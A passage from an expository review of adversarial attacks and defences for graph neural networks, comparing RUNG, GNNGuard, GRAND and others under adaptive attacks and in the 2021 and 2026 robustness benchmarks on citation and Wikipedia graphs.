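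The threshold can also remove useful links. In the example from the section on adversarial training, the theory paper $p$ had misleading words that gave it the value −1, and its only neighbour, which had the value 4, corrected the prediction. The normalised difference between them is 3.54, so RUNG removes this link and misclassifies $p$ even without an attack.

### Results under adaptive attacks

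Hou and colleagues ran PGD attacks against each network itself, using five random splits of the data. The table gives the percentage of target nodes on Cora ML that each network classified correctly under local evasion attacks. Attack budgets are relative to the target's degree.

| Network | Clean | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
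| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| HANG | 83.1 | 71.2 | 60.1 | 39.5 | 5.6 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| TWIRLS | 83.3 | 71.3 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| TWIRLS with a cut-off | 82.0 | 70.7 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 40.7 |
| RUNG, unsquared penalty | 84.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 53.3 | 14.0 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

The last two rows differ only in the penalty, so they are the best evidence for the bias argument. At a budget of 200%, the new penalty raises accuracy from 14.0% to 69.3%. The cut-off in TWIRLS also helps, but much less. This may be partly because TWIRLS usually computes its weights only once, halfway through its averaging steps, so adversarial links have their full effect until then.

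RUNG loses its lead over the MLP as the attack budget grows. On Cora ML, the two are level at a budget of 50%, and RUNG is slightly worse from 100% onwards. On Citeseer, RUNG falls from 77.3% on clean graphs to 61.3% at a budget of 200%, while the MLP scores 69.3%. The unsquared version also beat RUNG on Citeseer at budgets of 20% (75.3% against 70.7%) and 50% (73.3% against 69.3%). The results for single nodes vary by 5 to 10 points between splits, so small differences mean little.

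The global attacks affect many more nodes and give steadier figures. Budgets are shares of all links.

| Network | Cora ML, clean | 10% | 20% | 40% | Citeseer, clean | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| GCN | 85.0 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 48.4 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 41.2 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 74.6 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 51.9 |
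| RUNG, unsquared penalty | 85.8 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 59.8 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 53.9 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 65.1 | 74.3 | 69.8 | 67.6 | 65.3 |

On Cora ML, RUNG and Soft Median are practically equal up to an attack budget of 10%. RUNG is 2.3 points more accurate at 20% and 7 points more accurate at 40%, but at 40% it is no better than an MLP. On Citeseer, RUNG helps at a smaller budget, since at 10% it still beats the MLP and Soft Median does not. The new penalty lowers accuracy on clean graphs by about one point.

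Under global attacks with a budget of 10%, RUNG's lead over Soft Median was largest on ogbn-arxiv, where Hou and colleagues used PR-BCD. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 41.8% for the GCN, from 71.2% to 50.1% for Soft Median, and from 70.2% to 61.2% for RUNG. At a budget of 1%, RUNG was no better than Soft Median.

RUNG did about as well under poisoning as under evasion. The attack the paper describes keeps the network's weights fixed, so the poisoning tests were probably weaker than attacks that differentiate through training. Under an injection attack that added 100 nodes to Citeseer, RUNG kept 51.1% accuracy, compared with 38.9% for Soft Median and 28.1% for the GCN, but all three were well below the MLP on the same graph. Adversarial training raised RUNG's accuracy on Cora ML from 71.8% to 77.3% at an attack budget of 20%.

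### Ablations

To measure the bias, Hou and colleagues calculated the distance between each node's aggregated features on the clean and attacked graphs. This distance grew with the attack budget under the unsquared penalty but stayed near zero in RUNG.

RUNG runs its MLP before aggregation, and this order matters as much as the penalty. Building the same weighting into a GCN, which applies learned weights between aggregation steps, lowered accuracy on Cora ML at a 20% budget from 71.8% to 64.3%. Returning to the unsquared penalty in the original design lowered it by only 3.7 points. The distances between linked nodes were about four times less correlated from one layer to the next in a GCN than in APPNP, so a link that looks suspicious in a GCN's first layer may look normal in its second. Running the MLP first does not make a network robust by itself, since APPNP also does this and did no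 better than a GCN under global attacks.

The threshold $\gamma$ affects the results more than any other setting. A low threshold cuts more links, which helps at large attack budgets but lowers accuracy on clean graphs. The best value was near 0.5 at budgets of 20% to 40%, but all the reported results use $\gamma=3$. Hou and colleagues chose the most robust setting that lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. They took the corresponding settings for the other defences from the original papers, so part of RUNG's lead may come from tuning.

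### Links below the threshold

An attacker who knows $\gamma$ would choose hostile papers that are closer to the target. In the example, three links to papers with the value −4 leave RUNG's result at 1.51, but three links to papers with the value −1 lower it to 0.22, and a fourth flips the prediction. The adaptive attacks on RUNG did this too, linking nodes that differed less than the nodes linked in attacks on other networks. The penalty forces the attacker to use weaker links and more of them, but each one still adds a pull of $1-y/\gamma$.

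An attacker can also get past the threshold by exploiting degree normalisation. The difference $y$ is calculated from features divided by $\sqrt d$, which makes a paper with many links look closer to other papers. If the single hostile paper in the example has a degree of 12 instead of 3, its difference from $t$ falls from 2.89 to 1.73, and the result for $t$ falls from 1.77 to 1.29. In a GCN, the higher degree had the opposite effect and prevented the flip. These figures are calculated from the formula for one layer, and a trained network may behave differently.

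RUNG also cannot restore a deleted link. If the attacker removes all of a paper's genuine neighbours, RUNG can at best fall back on the MLP's output for that paper. Hou and colleagues note that almost all the changes in their attacks were additions, so their results are little evidence of how RUNG would perform against an attacker who mainly deletes links.

It is also unclear how strong the attacks were. Beyond $\gamma$, both the weight and its gradient are exactly zero, which obstructs gradient attacks just as GNNGuard's cut-off does. Mujkanovic and colleagues softened such cut-offs in the attacker's copy of the network, but the RUNG paper does not describe doing this. It also does not use their brute-force search, which was usually the strongest local attack in their study.

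The transfer tests give some evidence that misleading gradients did not seriously weaken the direct attack on RUNG. Hou and colleagues applied attacks computed on every other network to RUNG, and all of them did less damage than the direct attack. At a 40% budget on Cora ML, RUNG kept 77.9% accuracy under changes computed on a GCN and 65.1% under the direct attack. If misleading gradients had seriously weakened the direct attack, some transferred attack would probably have done more damage, as happened with HANG-quad.

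### Tests by other groups

Ngo and colleagues included RUNG and ElasticGNN in their 2026 benchmark. On the three citation graphs, the attacks fooled RUNG on an average of 18.8% of targets with one change and 33.2% with five, compared with 23.4% and 43.9% for ElasticGNN. By these averages RUNG came second to GNNGuard, although the benchmark's main text ranks GRAND second. RUNG was the best defence on the heterophilous graphs. The benchmark excludes attacks designed around a defence's mechanism, so it does not test the weaknesses described above.

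*Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) reports that its method reached 80.6% accuracy on Cora after Metattack changed 5% of the links, compared with 75.5% for RUNG and 55.3% for a GCN. The low GCN figure makes the comparison hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues measured 76.6% for a GCN under the same attack and budget. The 2025 paper describes its method as resilient to adaptive attacks, but it reports robustness tests only against random link changes, Metattack and small PGD changes to the features.

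## Benchmarks with fixed attacks, and why they rank the defences differently

The 2022 test needed a new attack for each defence, and some of these took days to build. A benchmark runs the same published attacks against every network under the same rules. This makes it practical to compare many networks on many graphs, but the attacks are not tailored to any particular defence.

### The 2021 benchmark

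Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, made the first attempt at a common standard. They complained that earlier papers used different datasets, splits and budgets, mostly on graphs with fewer than 10,000 nodes. Their benchmark follows three rules:

- **Black box.** The attacker sees the graph and the training labels but not the defended network, although he may query it a limited number of times. The defender does not know the attack.
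- **Inductive.** The test nodes are absent during training. A 2020 competition, the KDD Cup, had left them in, so defenders could memorise the genuine nodes and pick out the injected ones.
- **Evasion only.** The attacker cannot touch the training graph.

In these benchmarks, the attacker either changes a limited share of the links or adds new nodes with a limited number of links. The attacker cannot see the defended model, so they have to train a surrogate, design the attack against it, and then use that attack on the defended model.

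The benchmark started with twelve attacks and five defences: RGCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard, adversarial training and layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the features after each layer to keep training stable. It was not designed as a defence, but Zheng and colleagues found that both it and adversarial training could make various networks significantly more robust. They cite GRAND as a robust architecture, but it is not among the five defences.

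### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues set out to cover attacks on single nodes, poisoning, and graphs with little homophily, all of which the 2021 benchmark had left out. They tested nine defences on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, Squirrel and Chameleon, and used the larger ogbn-arxiv graph only for undefended networks.

More than three quarters of the study's 453,461 training runs served only to choose each network's settings. For every split of the data, Ngo and colleagues tried all combinations from a fixed list and kept the one with the best validation accuracy on the clean graph. The list had 4,374 combinations for GRAND, 324 for RGCN and 48 for GNNGuard.

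They then attacked 50 nodes that the chosen network classified correctly: ten with the most links, ten with the fewest, ten with the largest margin between the true class and the runner-up, ten with the smallest margin, and ten chosen at random. The attacker could change one to five links per target. For evasion, they left the network as it was; for poisoning, they retrained it on the same altered graph, so none of the attacks differentiated through training. The score is the percentage of targets misclassified. With five splits and three runs per split, each percentage is based on 750 attacked nodes.

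The seven attacks are Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, GOttack and L¹D-RND. SGA speeds up the search by looking only at the part of the graph around the target. GOttack, from 2025, narrows the candidates by the role that nodes play in small patterns of links. L¹D-RND is a nearly random baseline. SGA uses a simplified GCN as its surrogate, while Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD and GOttack use an ordinary GCN.

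### Results on the citation graphs

With one changed link on Cora, Nettack's evasion attack fooled the GCN on 29.6% of the targets and GNNGuard on 6.8%. With five changes, the figures were 63.7% and 25.1%.

The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified in the evasion setting after one change. For each graph, it gives the average over the seven attacks and the result of the most successful attack.

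| Network | Cora, average | Cora, strongest | Citeseer, average | Citeseer, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 26.7 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 34.5 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 34.1 | 20.5 | 45.5 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 22.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 21.7 | 20.0 | 25.7 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8 | 24.8 | 19.6 | 22.5 |
| GCORN | 22.3 | 28.5 | 19.5 | 26.7 |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5 | 24.7 | 21.3 | 23.3 |
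| GCN with injected noise | 23.7 | 28.4 | 27.0 | 35.6 |
| RGCN | 26.8 | 32.4 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

GNNGuard is far ahead by either measure. The benchmark's main text ranks GRAND second, but its appendix ranks RUNG second. Over evasion and poisoning, RUNG averages 18.8% and GRAND 20.3%, but these averages cover different graphs because RUNG exceeded the 120-hour limit on PubMed. In the evasion results above, GRAND is ahead on Cora and RUNG is ahead on Citeseer.

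Mujkanovic and colleagues scored networks in 2022 by their results under the strongest attack. By that measure, GRAND comes last on both Cora and Citeseer, behind even the undefended GCN. It trails the GCN by 11 points on Citeseer, but the gap on Cora is well within the variation between runs.

The order of the defences in the middle of the table means little. Ngo and colleagues also attacked undefended networks with fixed settings instead of tuned ones, which changed the attacks' success rates by 5.2 points on average and by up to 19. Several defences in the table differ by less than that.

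### An attack that is nearly random

The attack that puts GRAND last is L¹D-RND, which Ngo and colleagues devised as a sanity check. It needs no surrogate and no gradients. For each change, it tosses a coin to decide whether to add or remove a link:

1. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not linked to the target, and links the target to the one with the most links.
2. To remove one, it draws a random sample of the target's neighbours. It scores each by the total size of its own and its neighbours' features, and cuts the link to the one with the highest score.

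On PubMed, attacking 50 nodes with one change each took about 2 seconds, compared with 424 for Nettack and 4,115 for PGD.

This attack was weak against the GCN, with a success rate of 13.2% on Cora after one change. Against GRAND, its success rate was 34.1%, compared with 12.7% for Nettack. With two changes, the rates against GRAND were 63.5% for this attack and 30.0% for Nettack. Across all three citation graphs, all budgets and both settings, this attack was the strongest against GRAND in 26 of 30 tests.

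Ngo and colleagues suggest two reasons for its success against defences. It favours well-connected nodes, which can bring in a lot of information from elsewhere in the graph. It also makes changes unlike those of the optimised attacks that defences are designed to counter. The preference for well-connected nodes can explain only part of the effect on GRAND, because a plain random attack without that preference made GRAND misclassify 27.3% of the targets on Cora, more than twice as many as Nettack did.

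In the benchmark, one random change caused misclassification about twice as often in GRAND as in the GCN. This is hard to reconcile with the original GRAND paper, in which GRAND lost less accuracy than a GCN when Feng and colleagues added 10% random links to Cora. The tests differ in several ways, including how targets were chosen and whether links could be deleted, and neither paper resolves the discrepancy.

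The changes that Nettack computed on a GCN were less effective against GRAND than random ones, so testing a defence with a transferred attack may reveal little about its robustness. Without the random baseline, GRAND would have averaged 13.3% on Cora and had a clear lead over every defence except GNNGuard.

### Graphs where linked nodes differ

On Squirrel and Chameleon, the two graphs of Wikipedia pages, RUNG was the best defence against evasion, but GRAND had lower error rates than RUNG under poisoning. Ngo and colleagues name RUNG as the best defence on these graphs, which the poisoning results don't support. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified after one change, averaged over the seven attacks.

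| Graph and setting | GCN | GRAND | RUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel, evasion | 38.9 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Squirrel, poisoning | 41.6 | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| Chameleon, evasion | 36.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Chameleon, poisoning | 43.8 | 4.8 | 12.3 |

Some of RUNG's errors under poisoning probably come from retraining rather than from the attack. On Squirrel, Nettack succeeded on 6.5% of the targets with one changed link and 6.8% with five. If the changed links had caused these errors, five changes should have caused clearly more than one.

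The low figures for GRAND and RUNG are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defence. The benchmark's appendix wrongly describes them as a sharp deterioration compared with the citation graphs.

A low error rate does not show that a defence is useful. GNNGuard, for example, removed every link from Chameleon, which gave it an error rate of zero under every attack at every budget.

The score rewards this because it counts only nodes that the network classified correctly before the attack. An MLP, which the benchmark does not include, would score zero, the best possible result, in every evasion test. Yet if an attack made a GCN misclassify 30% of the Cora papers it had classified correctly, its accuracy would fall from 81.5% to about 57%, slightly above the MLP's 55.1%.

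This objection matters less for GNNGuard on the citation graphs, where Zhang and Zitnik found that it changed a network's clean accuracy by less than two points. The objection could matter a lot for RUNG and GRAND on Squirrel and Chameleon. RUNG cuts links between nodes with very different features, so on these graphs it may cut most links and rely on each node's own features. Checking this would require comparing RUNG's clean accuracy with an MLP's.

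On Squirrel, four of the seven attacks fooled GNNGuard on exactly 35.7% of the targets at every budget from one to five changed links, in both evasion and poisoning. Because the rate was the same across these attacks and budgets, the changed links are unlikely to have caused the errors. The errors may instead come from predictions that vary from one evaluation to the next. On PubMed, FGA and PGD never fooled the noise-injected GCN, but Nettack fooled it on 60.5% of the targets with five changes, so the zeros for FGA and PGD look more like failed runs than robustness.

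### Why GNNGuard leads here but not in 2022

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that GNNGuard kept no meaningful advantage over a tuned GCN, while Ngo and colleagues rank it first by a wide margin. The two studies differ in at least five ways:

| | 2022 test | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Designed for each defence | Computed on a surrogate |
| Budget for one node | Up to 200% of its degree | One to five links |
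| Settings chosen for | Robustness and clean accuracy | Clean accuracy only |
| Result for each network | Strongest attack at each budget | Each attack separately, and averages |
| Nodes counted | Whole test set in global attacks | Chosen nodes, all correct beforehand |

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of attack, since the studies' results agree where they measure similar things. In 2022, GNNGuard also clearly beat the GCN on graphs altered to fool the GCN, and it lost its lead only when the attack accounted for GNNGuard's filter.

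If an attacker can add only one link, the filter completely undoes a transferred attack when it removes that link. An attacker who knows about the filter can instead add a link that the filter will keep.

For RGCN there is little disagreement to explain, since both studies found it close to the GCN on citation graphs.

The difference in tuning mainly disadvantages the GCN. Ngo and colleagues considered only dropout rates of 50% to 70% for it, while the robust GCN in 2022 used 90%. Part of each defence's lead over the GCN may therefore come from the GCN being a weaker baseline.

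### The adaptive version of PR-BCD

Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD directly on some defended networks and reported only marginal differences from the version computed on a GCN. This test is too narrow to show that knowing the defence hardly helps an attacker.

The benchmark's adaptive test covered only ElasticGNN and RGCN, not its three best defences, GNNGuard, GRAND and RUNG. In the 2022 test, knowing the defence helped the attacker much less against RGCN than against GNNGuard. A plain gradient attack would also have been a weak test of GNNGuard, because GNNGuard obstructs gradients.

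The adaptive attack was sometimes weaker than the attack computed on a GCN. With two changes on Cora in the evasion setting, the adaptive attack fooled RGCN on 49.3% of the targets, while the GCN attack fooled it on 58.0%. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the changes computed on a GCN, so the best possible adaptive attack is at least as strong as the GCN attack. The lower figure therefore shows that the adaptive search missed better changes. On Squirrel, with one change, the adaptive attack was stronger, at 37.7% compared with 35.5% for the GCN attack.

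### How the choice of targets changes the result

Most papers since Nettack have chosen 40 targets: ten with a large classification margin, ten with a small one and twenty at random. Ngo and colleagues argue that this selection leaves out well-connected nodes and makes attacks look too strong. When they added the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest, attack success rates on undefended networks fell by 9.8 points on average, and by 15 points on PubMed.

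Across four undefended networks and three attacks, the share of misclassified nodes on Cora fell from 88% for nodes with one link to 61% for those with five, 31% for those with ten and 6% for those with fourteen. The decline was not perfectly steady, and the figures for well-connected nodes vary widely because small citation graphs have few of them.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found no such decline, because they set the budget for attacking a single node as a percentage of its number of links. By contrast, five changes here amount to 500% of the links of a node with one link, but 36% for a node with fourteen.

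A fixed number of changes per node is fairer if each change takes the attacker separate effort, such as creating a fake account or citation, because nodes with many links really are safer in that case. A percentage is fairer if the question is how much of its neighbourhood a node can lose before its class becomes doubtful, because five changes may alter the true class of a node that has only one link.

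Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences should concentrate on nodes with few links. Fang and colleagues provide some support, finding that SVD-GCN and Jaccard-GCN were both less accurate on these nodes after global poisoning. But a GCN shows the same pattern on the clean graphs, so the attack may explain only part of the difference.

### Which attacker is realistic?

Both teams justify their benchmark's rules as more realistic than giving attackers full knowledge of the defence. Zheng and colleagues argue that companies usually train a network and then keep it secret, so attackers have to work from outside, after training. They also consider added nodes more realistic than changed links, since anyone can open a new account but few people can edit other people's connections. Ngo and colleagues call full access to the network a strong and often unrealistic assumption, and regard a single changed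 link as a realistic attack.

The main counterargument is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Zheng and colleagues accept this, writing that a general defence should keep part of its robustness even when attackers know something about it. They respond by running every attack against many defences, so that an attack tailored to one of them gains little overall. This encourages attacks that work broadly, but it does not measure how well each defence withstands an attack tailored to it.

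The benchmarks' assumptions also weaken the case for treating the defence as secret. In both, the attacker has the whole graph and the training labels, which a company would normally guard at least as closely as the name of its defence. With that data and the public code, an attacker could train a copy of GNNGuard and attack the copy, without needing access to the deployed network.

An attacker may not need to know the exact defence. The injection attacks by Chen and colleagues and the poisoned graphs made for ProGNN were created without access to GNNGuard, and both weakened it.

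Fixed attacks are still a fair test of one common threat, an attacker who downloads a published tool and runs it with its usual surrogate model. GNNGuard offers substantial protection against that attacker on citation graphs. The results are much less informative about an attacker who has a reason to study the target and time to adapt.

### Large graphs and text features

The problem of scale that Zheng and colleagues described in 2021 remained in 2026. On ogbn-arxiv, Ngo and colleagues could complete only three attacks on two undefended networks within 120 hours. FGA and PGD ran out of memory, and Nettack took about 21 minutes for one change to one node. SGA was the strongest of the three completed attacks, fooling the GCN on 36.7% of the targets with one change and 58.7% with five, compared with 23.3% and 39.3% for PR-BCD. These figures come from a single split of the data.

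The benchmark has no results for defended networks on ogbn-arxiv, so it does not show whether GNNGuard would keep its lead there. The graph also differs from Cora in describing each paper by 128 continuous values derived from its text, rather than by a list of its words. Language models produce similar features.

Such features could help or harm a defence that filters links by similarity. If they separate subjects better than shared words do, an attacker will find fewer papers that are similar to the target but belong to another class. But GNNGuard removes links below a fixed cosine similarity of 0.1, so it will keep almost every link if most pairs of papers score above that. The closest evidence is a test on ogbn-arxiv by Mujkanovic and colleagues, in which a cosine filter failed under an adaptive attack.
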